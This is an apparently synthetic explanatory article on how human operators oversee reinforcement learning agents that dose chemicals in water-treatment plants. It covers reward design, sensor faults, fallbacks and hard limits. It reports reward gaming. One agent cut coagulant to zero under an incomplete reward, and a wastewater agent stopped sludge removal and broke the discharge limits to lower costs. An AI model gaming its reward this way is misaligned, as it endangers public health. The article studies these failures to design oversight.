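# Human operator oversight of reinforcement learning agents that control industrial plants

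## How a plant is controlled and where the learning agent fits

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A small number of industrial plants now use such software, called an agent, to read the sensors and adjust chemical doses, pump speeds or valves. Human operators supervise the agent and can act on the plant from the control room or while on call. They remain responsible for events that the agent cannot sense, that were absent from its training, or that it cannot correct.

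Much of the public detail about such agents in water treatment comes from Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, Canada. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* that software from the start-up RL Core Technologies (now RLCore) adjusts the chemical doses there and decides how often to wash the filters. The company's founders are fellows at Amii, an Alberta research institute, whose *From Research to Reality* reports that three water and wastewater plants use the technology. The savings look real but moderate. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical use and 15% less water lost in filter washing, while RLCore advertises 15–25% less chemical and energy use across its live sites. Neither gives the baseline or the period for its figures.

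### From river to tap

A surface-water plant removes particles from river or lake water and then kills the remaining microbes. The first step is coagulation, in which pumps add a coagulant, often an aluminium salt, and a mixer brings the fine particles together until they clump. Filtration then removes the clumps with a bed of sand or, at Drayton Valley, a membrane. The filter clogs as it works, so the plant regularly backwashes it by running clean water through it in reverse and sending the dirty water to waste. Disinfection comes last, usually with chlorine, which needs time in contact with the water to kill the microbes.

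These steps depend on one another. Liu (2022) studied a small pilot plant that shares a building and a water source with the Drayton Valley works. The thesis, *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, explains that organic matter left over from coagulation reacts with chlorine. Too little coagulant can therefore weaken disinfection downstream, while too much coagulant builds up on the membranes and shortens their life.

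The right dose also changes with the river water. In winter, clean water flows under the ice. The spring melt raises turbidity (cloudiness, measured in NTU) and organic matter, as Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) show in a year of sensor data from the site. Operators traditionally adjust the dose for these changes using jar tests. They take samples of the incoming water, add a different dose to each, pick the dose that leaves the least turbidity, and then, according to Liu, tend to add some more as a margin. The test is slow, and Janjua and colleagues note that the dose typically changes no more than once a day.

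### The control layers

The lowest layer of a plant's control system consists of sensors, which take measurements, and actuators, such as pumps, valves and mixers, which act on the process. The Drayton Valley system reports 480 values every second, some of them physical measurements and some internal states of the equipment.

Above them sit the control loops. An operator enters a setpoint, the target value for a tank level or a dosing rate, and a PID loop works to hold it. The loop takes the error $e$, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes

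$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

where $u$ is the command to the pump or valve. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the speed at which the error is changing. Engineers tune the constants $K$ when they commission the loop.

Supervisory control comes next, sequencing the plant through its modes (production, backwash, standby), raising alarms and letting people read trends and change setpoints. The computers, screens and controllers that do all this make up the control system, whose parts engineers call SCADA, DCS and PLCs. Some plants add model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to choose the best moves over the next minutes or hours. "Conventional control" means PID and model predictive control, neither of which uses a learned policy. It can be quite adaptive. Villez (2023) reports in *Foundational Control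 Methods For Water Treatment Systems* that model predictive control found a new optimum after an unmeasured change in feed water salinity, without operator intervention.

Interlocks are separate from normal control. They stop or isolate equipment automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, for instance by closing an outlet valve when filtered water turns too cloudy. The operator can intervene in every other layer by changing a setpoint, switching a loop to manual, or walking out to turn a valve by hand, but ideally cannot intervene in the interlocks.

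An agent can operate at either of two levels in this structure. In water treatment, it usually takes over choosing the setpoint from a person. The product described in RLCore's *Deployment & Integration* writes setpoint updates into the existing control system, and the lower-level loops carry them out. If the agent stops, those loops keep holding the last setpoint, which may be acceptable for an hour but may be wrong by the next storm.

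The other choice is to let the agent drive the valve or pump directly, as it does at the ENEOS chemical plant in Japan. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) tested an agent as the feedback controller on a laboratory cascade of water tanks. To track the setpoint accurately over a range of conditions, the agent needed the accumulated error as an input, which is also what the integral term in PID control uses. The tank experiment tested only whether the agent could match standard control; the paper based its case for learning on a harder pH-control task where PID fell short. An agent in this position has no control loop beneath it to smooth a bad command, and if operators switch it off, something else must take over the valve at once.

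### What the agent learns

Reinforcement learning describes control as a repeated exchange. At each step the agent receives a description of the plant (the state), chooses an action, and receives a number (the reward) that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

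The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Liu's coagulant agent makes this concrete. Strictly speaking it never saw the full state, only twelve observations, among them the current dose, the flow, the water temperature, the turbidity at three points and the plant's mode. It had three actions: raise the dose by 0.5 mL/min, lower it by 0.5, or leave it alone, always between 0 and 10 mL/min. The reward was the sum of three penalties:

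- for filtered-water turbidity $T$ of 0.1 NTU or more, $-111.11\,(T-0.1)-5$, and otherwise nothing;
- for an ultraviolet reading $U$ of 0.9 or less, $50\,(U-0.9)-5$, and otherwise nothing. $U$ is the share of ultraviolet light that passes through the water, and organic matter lowers it;
- for the dose $D$ in mL/min, $-0.1\,D$.

Suppose the dose is 4 mL/min, turbidity is 0.15 NTU and the ultraviolet reading is fine. The reward is −10.56 for turbidity and −0.4 for chemical, or about −11 in total. If four upward steps bring the dose to 6 mL/min and turbidity falls to 0.08 NTU, the reward becomes −0.6. The extra chemical lowers the reward by 0.2, but the drop in turbidity raises it by 10.56. A policy that has learned this will raise the dose when the water looks similar.

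Liu's first version of the reward penalised only turbidity and dose, with no ultraviolet term. The experiment ran in winter, when the incoming water was so clean that the membrane filter kept turbidity below the limit without any coagulant. In all five runs the agent cut the coagulant to zero, which was the optimal policy under that reward. The team learned only after talking to operators and engineers how strictly regulators limit free chlorine, which leftover organic matter uses up. The pilot had no sensor for free chlorine in the filtered water, so the team added the ultraviolet reading to the reward as a rough stand-in. Nobody was at risk, since the pilot sends its water to the drain. Some jurisdictions would have prohibited the policy regardless of turbidity. Idaho's rules, in Justia's *Section 58.01.08.300*, require conventional and direct filtration plants to add coagulant at all times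 while they run.

Delay caused more trouble. When Liu raised the dose from 0 to 10 mL/min, the ultraviolet reading took about 30 minutes to respond and three hours to level off. An agent that acts every three seconds takes 600 actions before its first one affects the reading. At the discount factor of 0.99 from the first experiment, a reward 600 steps away has a weight of about 0.002, so it has almost no influence on what the agent learns. The later agent, which used a neural network, showed no improvement after ten hours of acting every three seconds. With three minutes between actions, the same delay spans ten steps, the weight is about 0.9, and the reward rose. But that was a single short run, and Liu acknowledges that luck or drier weather could explain the rise.

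### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

Some agents learn in a simulator and then run on the plant with a fixed policy. Engineers can test the very policy that will run, but the simulator can be inaccurate. *When the plant learns to run itself*, Novo's survey of reinforcement learning in desalination, quotes the membrane researcher Mohtada Sadrzadeh on what simulators miss: feed water fluctuates, membranes age, and fouling develops unpredictably. Many plants, including Drayton Valley, have no simulator. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, which is to train the agent first on years of logged data and then let it keep adapting on live data.

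The best public evidence for continued learning at this site concerns prediction. Janjua and colleagues trained one agent only on logs and let another keep updating on new readings, and the second predicted sensor readings more accurately. This supports the claim that the plant drifts and that updating helps to track it. Neither agent controlled the plant, so the result does not show whether a dosing policy that keeps updating stays safe. RLCore nonetheless markets continual learning for control on live plants as its main advantage over fixed methods.

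Some approaches fall in between. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) describes training a policy on an emulation of the station, built from its historical records, then fine-tuning it on the real pumps. Janjua and colleagues also mention a building-cooling controller that updated once a day, which gives someone a chance to check each new version before it acts. If an agent updates continuously, the policy running the plant differs slightly from the one that passed testing.

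### Who decides, and who is there

In advisory mode the agent recommends an action and the operator decides whether to enter it. Basetwo, a Toronto company that Hemmadi also covers, makes software that recommends temperatures and pressures to engineers in chemical and pharmaceutical plants, who make the changes themselves. Most of the desalination systems in Novo's survey are also advisory, though none of them uses reinforcement learning. Sadrzadeh expects full closed-loop control in desalination to take another five to ten years.

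In closed-loop mode, the agent's actions go directly to the plant, while an operator supervises and can switch the agent off. Drayton Valley's main plant now uses this mode. Staff there used to adjust the coagulant by hand, but the agent in RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* now changes the setpoint on its own, within limits that operators manage. When an operator switches an agent off, control passes to a fallback in a transfer called the handover. The fallback may be conventional control, manual control or a safe shutdown.

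A plant is unattended when nobody is on site, regardless of how it is controlled. Plants ran this way on conventional control long before anyone proposed a learning agent. Regulators have wanted safeguards in return, such as those in the policy statement on unattended operation in the Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), which several US states and Ontario developed together. Under that statement, every major alarm must shut the plant down automatically, and the plant may not restart itself afterwards. A certified operator must be on standby with remote control of the plant and within "a reasonable response time" of it, and must check the site in person at least once a day. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* page lists a 2022 edition as current, so a designer should use the wording in that edition.

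The combination of the two distinctions matters more than either label alone. Closed-loop mode is the same software setting whether the operator is at the screen at noon or asleep beside a phone at 3 a.m., and vendors and regulators can describe both situations as human oversight.

### What else operators do

Adjusting setpoints is a small part of an operator's job, and the agent does not do most of the rest. For example, operators take samples by hand. Imperial County Public Health Department's *Operations Plan Requirements* (2025), a Californian checklist for surface-water plants, includes a sampling schedule for turbidity, pH, temperature, chlorine residual and coliform bacteria. Operators use some of these samples to check online sensors that may have drifted. Ordinary online sensors do not measure coliform bacteria, and the laboratory test for them takes about a day.

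Operators also clean and calibrate the sensors. Janjua and colleagues show that readings become noisy as moisture and dirt build up, and become steady again after a cleaning, so the quality of the agent's data depends on this maintenance. Operators also check the plant in person, and may hear a failing pump or smell something odd at the intake. They make repairs, handle chemical deliveries, replace filters and decide whether to take the plant out of service. When the water may be unsafe, they telephone the laboratory for an urgent test and the health authority about a warning to the public.

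An agent's inputs can be much more limited. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) uses a simulated network in which a controller doses chlorine at five stations, based on chlorine readings from 17 points and flow readings from two pipes. The simulation includes contamination events, which the controller can detect only through their effect on the chlorine and can respond to only by changing the chlorine dose.

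### An example plant

An invented plant makes the timing concrete:

- It treats 300 m³ of river water an hour.
- Its chlorine contact tank holds 600 m³, so water spends 600 ÷ 300 = 2 hours inside.
- An agent in closed-loop mode sets the coagulant dose and the chlorine dose.
- Operators staff the site by day. At night one operator is on call, 45 minutes away.

The tank is treated as plug flow, meaning water moves through in order without mixing. Real tanks mix somewhat and let some water through early, so two hours is a little high.

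Suppose the chlorine feed fails at 2 a.m., no interlock acts, and an alarm reaches the operator at once. By the time the operator arrives at 2:45, 225 m³ of unchlorinated water has entered the tank. The first of it will leave at 4:00, so the operator has 75 minutes to find the fault and stop the outflow. If the only chlorine analyser is at the tank outlet, there is no sign of trouble until 4:00. The operator then arrives at 4:45, when 225 m³ of unchlorinated water has already gone towards the town and the tank holds another 600 m³.

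## Finding the events the agent cannot handle alone

Some events the agent cannot handle alone, such as a failed chlorine feed, are easy to think of, but the designer needs the full list early because the agent's limits, the alarms and the staffing all depend on it. The practical way to draw it up is to walk through the plant with the people who run it. Together they can ask what happens if each sensor's reading is missing or false, and what happens if each pump or valve stops responding. They can then go through the operating modes, the seasons, past incident reports, and the telephone calls that have led operators to change something.

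Each event then gets four questions:

1. Can the agent observe it?
2. Did the agent's training include it?
3. Does the agent have an action that helps?
4. Does the agent's reward express what matters?

If any answer is "no", the agent should not handle the event. The event need not go to a person, since a fallback or an interlock may handle it faster. An answer of "partly" should count as "no" until somebody has tested it.

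### What the agent cannot observe

An agent that receives sensor readings instead of the plant's full state faces what is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process:

$$(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of true plant states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$. The agent has to choose its action from $h_t$, the history of its observations and actions. The most it can extract from that history is a belief about the state:

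$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Suppose two states produce the same readings, with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does. The agent cannot tell them apart from any history of readings, so it behaves the same way in both. If one state requires more chlorine and the other does not, the agent gets one of them wrong, however long it trained.

History does help when a hidden condition shows up gradually. The predictors that Janjua and colleagues built for the Drayton Valley pilot kept a running average of every sensor,

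$$z_t = \beta z_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,o_t$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old readings fade. An average like this can reflect a filter that is slowly clogging. It contains nothing about events that have yet to reach a sensor, and Janjua and colleagues list several: snow building up along the watershed, a change in farming practice upstream, a fire in town that suddenly draws on the plant. They considered it impractical to install sensors for all of these.

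Staff sometimes know about conditions inside the plant that are hidden from the agent. *Herricks WTW Loss of Disinfection*, an incident report from Scotland's drinking water regulator (DWQR), describes a plant that lost chlorine dosing in September 2021 after two months of increasingly erratic dosing. Staff had found that one of the two dosing pumps performed poorly and had stopped the daily switching between them. They had also inhibited an automatic shutdown linked to the weaker pump. An agent reading flows and pump speeds would not have this information unless somebody entered it. Temporary arrangements like these belong on the list for as long as they last.

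### Readings that are missing or false

A missing reading is the easier problem, provided the software marks it as missing. The pilot software Liu describes filled gaps with zeros and could not tell a gap from a true zero. Under Liu's reward, a lost turbidity signal could look like perfectly clear water and incur no penalty, while a lost ultraviolet reading would incur a penalty of 50 ($50\,(0-0.9)-5=-50$). Liu's later version ignored any turbidity or ultraviolet reading more than two standard deviations from its running average. This rule removes spikes but does not catch slow drift, and as written it would also discard a real jump in turbidity for as long as the jump lasted.

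Short gaps in sensor data may do little damage when the missing readings are flagged for the software. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tested a learned plant simulator with some of its recent readings removed. A short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2%. The longest outage, across several sensors, raised the error for nitrate by 9.6% and for the other variables by less. The simulator makes forecasts for operators and does not control the plant, so the result supports only the claim that a model can tolerate flagged gaps.

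False readings are worse, because nothing indicates to the controller that they are wrong. DWQR investigated a case at the Glassford reservoir in 2018. The chlorine sensor correctly measured 0.7 mg/L, but because of a scaling error the dosing control received 0. Extra chlorine went into the supply for about 18 hours, and Scottish Water calculated that levels may have reached 3.5 mg/L. No learning agent was to blame, but a learned policy that received the same zero could also have added chlorine.

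A cyberattacker can deliberately falsify readings, as the scaling error did by accident, and can make several false readings agree with one another. Cross-checks between sensors catch an ordinary fault because its readings don't match the others, so they may miss such an attack. The attacker may also change the agent's commands on their way to the pump. Because the agent reads and acts through the control system, it can't check the water independently, but an operator can take a sample at the outlet and test it.

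### A chlorine analyser that reads high

The example plant's chlorine analyser, at the outlet of the contact tank, measures chlorine through a thin membrane. Fouling normally makes this type of sensor read low. According to an Emerson manual reposted on ManualsOnline, a dirty membrane lets less chlorine through, which reduces the sensor's current. A vendor's white paper on Water Online describes a Wessex Water site where iron deposits made the analyser under-read. The PID loop compensated, and the true chlorine level rose by roughly 10% over each operating cycle.

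For a fouled analyser to read high, something else has to go wrong. One way is for a technician to calibrate it while it is dirty:

1. The true chlorine level is 1.0 mg/L, which is also the target. Dirt cuts the signal by 30%, so the display shows 0.7.
2. The technician compares the display with a hand test and scales the signal up by 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. The display returns to 1.0.
3. Over the next day the dirt gradually washes off. Whenever the display creeps above 1.0, the agent trims the dose a little.
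4. The dose started at 1.8 mg/L, of which the water consumed 0.8. By 8 p.m. the agent has lowered it to 1.5.
5. The true level at the outlet is now 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 mg/L. The display shows 0.7 × 1.43 = 1.0.

Disinfection rules commonly multiply the chlorine concentration by the contact time. The plant used to achieve 1.0 mg/L × 120 min = 120 mg·min/L and now achieves 84. Suppose its permit requires 100, which means 0.83 mg/L at the outlet, and the interlock closes the outlet valve if the reading falls to 0.85 mg/L. The interlock uses the same analyser, so the valve stays open. If the next hand test is at 8 a.m., at least 12 h × 300 m³/h = 3,600 m³ of under-disinfected water will have left the plant by then.

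Every value on the screen looks normal. Chlorine is on target, flow and turbidity have not changed, and operators have seen a dose of 1.5 before, when the river was clean. The agent's reward has gone up because it is using 17% less chlorine. Liu points out that a plant has no separate reward signal, so engineers construct the reward from sensor readings, and errors in the readings carry over into the reward. An agent that keeps learning on the plant would also learn from these hours that the lower dose works.

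A PID loop would make the same mistake, and a person might too. Water Online's *Every Bad Chlorine Reading Costs You Twice* (2026) warns that falsely high readings lead operators to trim the dose too early. The case therefore doesn't support manual dosing. Still, entering each cut by hand would give an operator a chance to wonder why the water needed less chlorine than yesterday, and closed-loop mode removes that chance.

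The water appears to consume 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 mg/L, down from 0.8, though its temperature and organic content are the same. Software can raise an alarm on that difference without new hardware, but it cannot identify the cause. A fall in pH would also make the analyser read high, because above pH 7 each rise of 0.1 lowers the signal by about 5%, according to the Emerson manual. Someone has to take a sample and inspect the sensor.

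### Conditions outside the training

Distribution shift means that the data the agent receives from the plant differ from its training data. Sometimes the readings are new, as when the river is muddier than anything in the logs. In other cases the readings look familiar but the plant responds differently, because an ageing membrane or a new brand of coagulant, for example, has changed $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Software can flag a reading outside its past range fairly easily, but a changed response is harder to notice because each individual reading is still within its past range.

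Changes in operating mode cause the most frequent shifts. Liu's pilot ran its cycle of standby, production, backwash and draining about 34 times a day. During the 90 seconds of backwash, the reversed flow can turn some pressure readings negative. What the agent learned about dosing in production does not apply during backwash, so Liu's later agent could not change the dose outside production. Start-up after a long shutdown needs similar treatment, but it is much rarer than backwash, so the logs contain few examples.

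Slower changes are the subject of the Drayton Valley prediction study. A year of its data holds about 31 million snapshots of the plant, or 15 billion individual values. Janjua and colleagues removed the sensors that never changed, which left 185 of the 480. Their neural network took in those readings, a running average of each, and 14 further inputs, chiefly describing the plant's mode. It predicted a discounted sum of a sensor's future values, which is the return formula with the sensor reading $o$ in place of the reward. After each step the network adjusted its prediction $v$ to reduce the error

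$$\delta_t = o_{t+1} + \gamma\,v_{t+1} - v_t$$

This method, temporal-difference learning, lets the predictor update at every reading without waiting for the outcome it is predicting. The team tested it by replaying logs in order, as if they were live.

In the main test, the network trained on four days in November 2022 and predicted the fifth. Its predictions followed the target closely, and a repeat with data from May gave similar results. For five sensors, the relative error was lower than that of a standard forecast of the value exactly 100 steps ahead. The comparison is loose because a discounted sum is smoother than a single future value and so probably easier to predict. The network also predicted the pressure rise from a maintenance clean, but with the wrong shape.

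A longer test, in which the updating predictor beat the frozen one, showed how quickly training becomes outdated. The team trained both predictors on data from 1–23 November, used the last week of the month for tuning, and predicted water temperature and membrane pressure for the first week of December. Both predictors started far from the target, and only the updating one closed the gap. In the five-day test, training on logs alone had been good enough. Coblin and colleagues found that very small updates worked well a week after training but did worse as the months passed.

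However, updating alone cannot distinguish a change in the river from a change in the sensor. In the analyser case, an updating predictor would become very good at predicting the false reading.

For control, as opposed to prediction, the clearest recent evidence comes from a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent trained in simulation with the site's existing rules. In simulation, the agent cost less to run than the rules (7.2 against 8.8 cents per kWh) and had a slightly smaller temperature shortfall. On the real system, it cost slightly more, and its temperature shortfall was 3.5 K against 1.1 K for the rules. The simulator had matched measured gas and electricity use to within about 6%, but this was evidently not accurate enough.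 The real trials lasted only three days and began from different conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning on real process data to correct this kind of mismatch.

Engineers can also search for the failures in advance. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, subject trained policies to noise, delay and drift in simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. They call a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the scenarios in a "deployment contract", a written description of the conditions it must withstand. From the stress tests, a second model estimates each policy's failure rate $\hat p$. Policies with known results then supply a safety margin $q$:

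- if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$, deploy the policy;
- if $\hat p > 0.05$, reject it;
- otherwise abstain and leave the plant to conventional control.

In the simulations, 4.4% of the policies that passed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The mathematical guarantee is looser. Averaged over many policies, the chance that a policy is both approved and unsafe is at most 10%, and this holds only for the conditions in the contract. A method like this can put numbers in the "did training include it?" column, but only for events already on the list.

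### Events with no useful action

The third question is usually the quickest to answer. A dosing agent can change a dose, but it cannot replace a pump, clear a pipe or collect a sample. DWQR's *Forehill WTW Loss of disinfection* describes a plant where staff had skipped the checks required after maintenance. When the dosing pumps later made a routine switchover, no chlorine flowed. The controller did not detect the fault, and no alarm reached the control centre. An agent there might have detected the falling chlorine level and requested a higher dose, but the request would have had no effect.

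A working interlock can at least stop the water. DWQR found that six of the seven safeguards against the pump fault that occurred at a plant at Alligin in 2024 did not work effectively. In one case, staff had left the chlorine levels that trigger a shutdown too low after maintenance. An event should therefore go to an interlock only if someone regularly tests that interlock.

### Events the reward gets wrong

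The reward for Liu's winter agent, which cut the coagulant to zero, left something out. A reward can also fail by including everything but weighting it badly. Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, trained agents on a standard simulated wastewater plant. The reward was based on the plant's running cost, including a charge for pollutants discharged. An agent with seven controls cut the cost by 8.1% and stayed within the discharge limits. An agent that also controlled the removal of surplus sludge cut it by 11.5%, but its discharge broke the limits. It had all but stopped removing sludge, since disposal was the largest cost, and incurred the pollution charge instead.

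That error can be fixed by making the limit a hard constraint or raising the penalty for breaking it. It is harder to decide whether to supply water that may be unsafe or none at all. At Loch Calder in July 2021, chlorine dosing failed and staff could not find the cause. DWQR reports that the reservoirs supplying customers were running low, so staff restarted the flow and added chlorine directly to the buffer tanks. An hour later they shut the plant down again. The dosing had failed because plastic debris jammed a valve. Undisinfected water entered the supply for a total of 3 hours 22 minutes.

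Stopping the water also does harm. Utility Week's *Unacceptable quality blamed for Southern Water outages* reports that a change in chlorine levels triggered an automatic shutdown at the Hardham works in West Sussex, one of the causes of outages that left 25,000 households without water. An interlock always responds the same way. That is the right design for a short interruption, but when the reservoirs are nearly empty, someone has to weigh the risk of infection against dry taps, lost fire protection and a hospital without water.

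### The list for the example plant

The table applies the four questions to the example plant. The last column shows who or what responds first. An operator still has to follow up on most of the events that go to the fallback or the interlock.

| Event | Can observe it? | Trained on it? | Has a useful action? | Reward fits? | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storm raises turbidity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agent |
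| Backwash or start-up | Yes | Partly | No | No | Fallback |
| Spring melt muddier than any in the logs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Fallback |
| Chlorine signal lost | Yes, if marked as missing | Partly | Partly | No | Fallback |
| Chlorine feed fails | Yes, but late | No | No | Yes | Interlock |
| Chlorine analyser reads high | No | No | Yes, but no cue to use it | No | Operator |
| Fuel spill or farm chemical in the river | No | No | No | No | Operator |
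| Suspected cyberattack | No | No | No | No | Operator |
| Reservoirs nearly empty while disinfection is in doubt | Partly | No | No | No | Operator |

For the muddy spring melt, the fallback could be a fixed rule that sets the coagulant dose from turbidity and flow until an operator has done a jar test. If the plant loses the chlorine signal, it can dose chlorine in proportion to flow.

### Would more sensors, data and training remove the need for a person?

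They would help a good deal for several rows. A second chlorine analyser of a different type would reveal the false reading, as an added monitor did at Wessex Water. With two analysers, software can detect that one is wrong and switch to the fallback, and a third usually lets it identify which one. Operators could then take hand samples less often, but would still need to take some, because analysers that share a sample pipe or a bad calibration routine can be wrong together.

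Training could also include the start-ups and lost signals. Other software may take over part of the fallback's job. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), language-model agents choose a safe operating state and new setpoints after a fault in a simulated chemical reactor. These agents depend on the fault showing up as a deviation from reference values, so they could miss a fault that leaves the readings looking normal unless one of the cross-checks caught it.

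More data should help with the muddy spring melt, but the evidence from Drayton Valley is mixed. Coblin and colleagues built one model of the pilot from a week of logs and another from a year. The one-year model reproduced a wider range of behaviour for pressure and temperature. It was closer to later sensor readings for temperature, but the one-week model was closer for turbidity, and the result for pressure depended on the measure. The logs also cannot contain a melt that sets a new record. A good simulator could supply examples, but with the risk that Darmstadt illustrates.

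Even with new sensors, the agent could handle only part of a river contamination event alone. Each sensor detects only certain substances, and the first warning of a spill may still come by telephone. Software could read the call log and close the intake, which would be an improvement, but someone would still need to collect samples and agree with the health authority on what to tell the public.

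The remaining rows would not change. The chlorine failure still belongs to the interlock, which must work when the agent does not, however good the agent is. Someone also has to clear the valve. Extra sensors on the same network give a cyberattacker more signals to falsify, so the decisive check has to come from outside the network.

The utility can settle some of the choice between unsafe water and no water in advance, for example by setting the reservoir level at which staff must start calling for tankers. It could even include a penalty for each outcome in the agent's reward. People would still be making the choice, but earlier and with less knowledge of the emergency, and the agent would apply the same penalties whether or not the hospital had its own water tank.

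## Limiting the agent and providing a fallback

At night the example plant's operator is 45 minutes away. Until someone arrives, the plant depends on safeguards that restrict the agent or take control from it. The simplest is a pair of numerical limits in the control system, and the most elaborate simulates the plant before every action. If these safeguards are not enough, the plant falls back to conventional control and, as a last resort, shuts down.

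### Range limits and rate limits

A range limit sets the lowest and highest value the agent may request. A rate limit sets how far the value may move in one step. If $a_t$ is the agent's proposal, $u_{t-1}$ the current dose and $r$ the rate limit, the control system computes

$$\bar a_t = \min(\max(a_t,\,u_{\min}),\,u_{\max}), \qquad u_t = \min(\max(\bar a_t,\,u_{t-1}-r),\,u_{t-1}+r)$$

Suppose the current chlorine dose is 2.0 mg/L and the agent proposes 4.0. The range limit cuts this to 3.0, and a rate limit of 0.2 per step cuts it again to 2.2, which the pump delivers. If the agent keeps proposing 4.0, the dose reaches 3.0 after five steps. At one step every ten minutes, that takes about 50 minutes, roughly as long as the operator needs to arrive.

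The rate limit has to apply per minute, whatever the number of actions. Liu's coagulant agent moved the dose in small steps, but acting every three seconds it could cross its whole range in a minute. Both limits also belong in the control system, outside the agent's software, so that retraining or a bug cannot alter them. (ENEOS also surrounds its agent with rule-based limits.)

The upper limit on the dose gives a lot of assurance for very little work. The US maximum for chlorine remaining in the water is 4.0 mg/L, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024). If the incoming water contains no chlorine, a dose of 3.0 mg/L cannot leave more than 3.0 mg/L, regardless of river conditions. This relies on the flow reading and the strength of the chlorine solution, since the control system uses both to work out the dose. By contrast, the simulated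 network in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* lets the controller inject up to 10,000 mg/L at each station and only scores it for breaking the chlorine limits, which is fine for comparing algorithms but unacceptable on a plant.

The lower limit on the dose is easier to neglect. When the chlorine analyser read high, the agent cut the dose from 1.8 to 1.5 mg/L over the day. The rate limit would not have prevented such a slow change. A lower limit of 1.7 mg/L would have stopped the cut while the true residual was still 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9 mg/L, above the 0.83 that the permit requires. It would also waste some chlorine, because when the river is clean and the water consumes only 0.5 mg/L, the plant would leave 1.2 mg/L in the water instead of 1.0. A utility that bought its agent to save chemicals will be tempted to set the limit too low.

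Many designers express limits as penalties in the reward instead. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) tested this on 330 cases from a water network's history. An agent trained only to respect the limits had 93% fewer violations than the recorded operation, but still had 661. An agent also trained to save money had 1,192 violations and saved 0.2%.

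The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses "statistical safety" to mean that the plant respects its limits on average. Hard safety means respecting them at every time step, and process plants typically need it both while the agent learns and afterwards. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026) recommends strict limits on the maximum dose and the pH, even though its wastewater agents learned from penalties and settled on low doses.

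Operators sometimes have to raise a limit. For example, a US rule reprinted by CustomsMobile lets utilities exceed the normal chlorine maximum for as long as public health requires it. Operators therefore need a quick, logged way to change the limits, and the agent should not be able to change them.

Designers can also give the agent less to control. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) describes an agent that tunes only the parameters of an existing operating recipe and its simple controllers. On a simulated industrial batch reactor, this approach came close to optimal control, and engineers could still read the recipe.

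### Watchdogs

Limits do not help when the agent stops sending messages, so the control system also needs a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a new message arrives from the agent. If the timer runs out, the control system switches to the fallback and raises an alarm. The timer has to run on separate hardware, because a timer on the agent's computer could stop if that computer crashed. A similar check should test the agent's inputs for old time stamps, missing values and readings that have not changed for an hour.

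If the example agent acts every ten minutes, a 25-minute timer allows for two missed messages. What the plant holds constant during those 25 minutes matters. Suppose the dose is 2.0 mg/L, the water consumes 1.0, and the flow rises from 300 to 350 m³/h:

- If the control system holds the pump speed, the dose falls to 1.71 mg/L and the residual to 0.71. Contact time is now 103 minutes, so the product is about 73 mg·min/L, well below the required 100. Once this water reaches the outlet, the interlock will stop the supply.
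- If it holds the dose in mg/L, a lower-level loop speeds up the pump, the residual stays at 1.0, and the product is about 103.

It also helps if the agent stops cleanly when it fails. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a supervisor for a simulated distillation column that uses a language model instead of reinforcement learning. If the connection to the model fails, the supervisor stops with a named error rather than retrying or switching to another model, so nobody can mistake a degraded supervisor for a working one. On a real plant, the watchdog would then take over.

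A watchdog only detects silence, though. An agent that sends a fresh but wrong dose every ten minutes will keep restarting the timer.

### Safety filters

Range and rate limits are normally the same in a storm as on a calm day. A safety filter instead tests each proposal against a model of the plant and changes it as little as necessary, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) proposed. At each step it solves

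$$u_t = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - a_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s_t, u, w) \in S_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for every } w \in W$$

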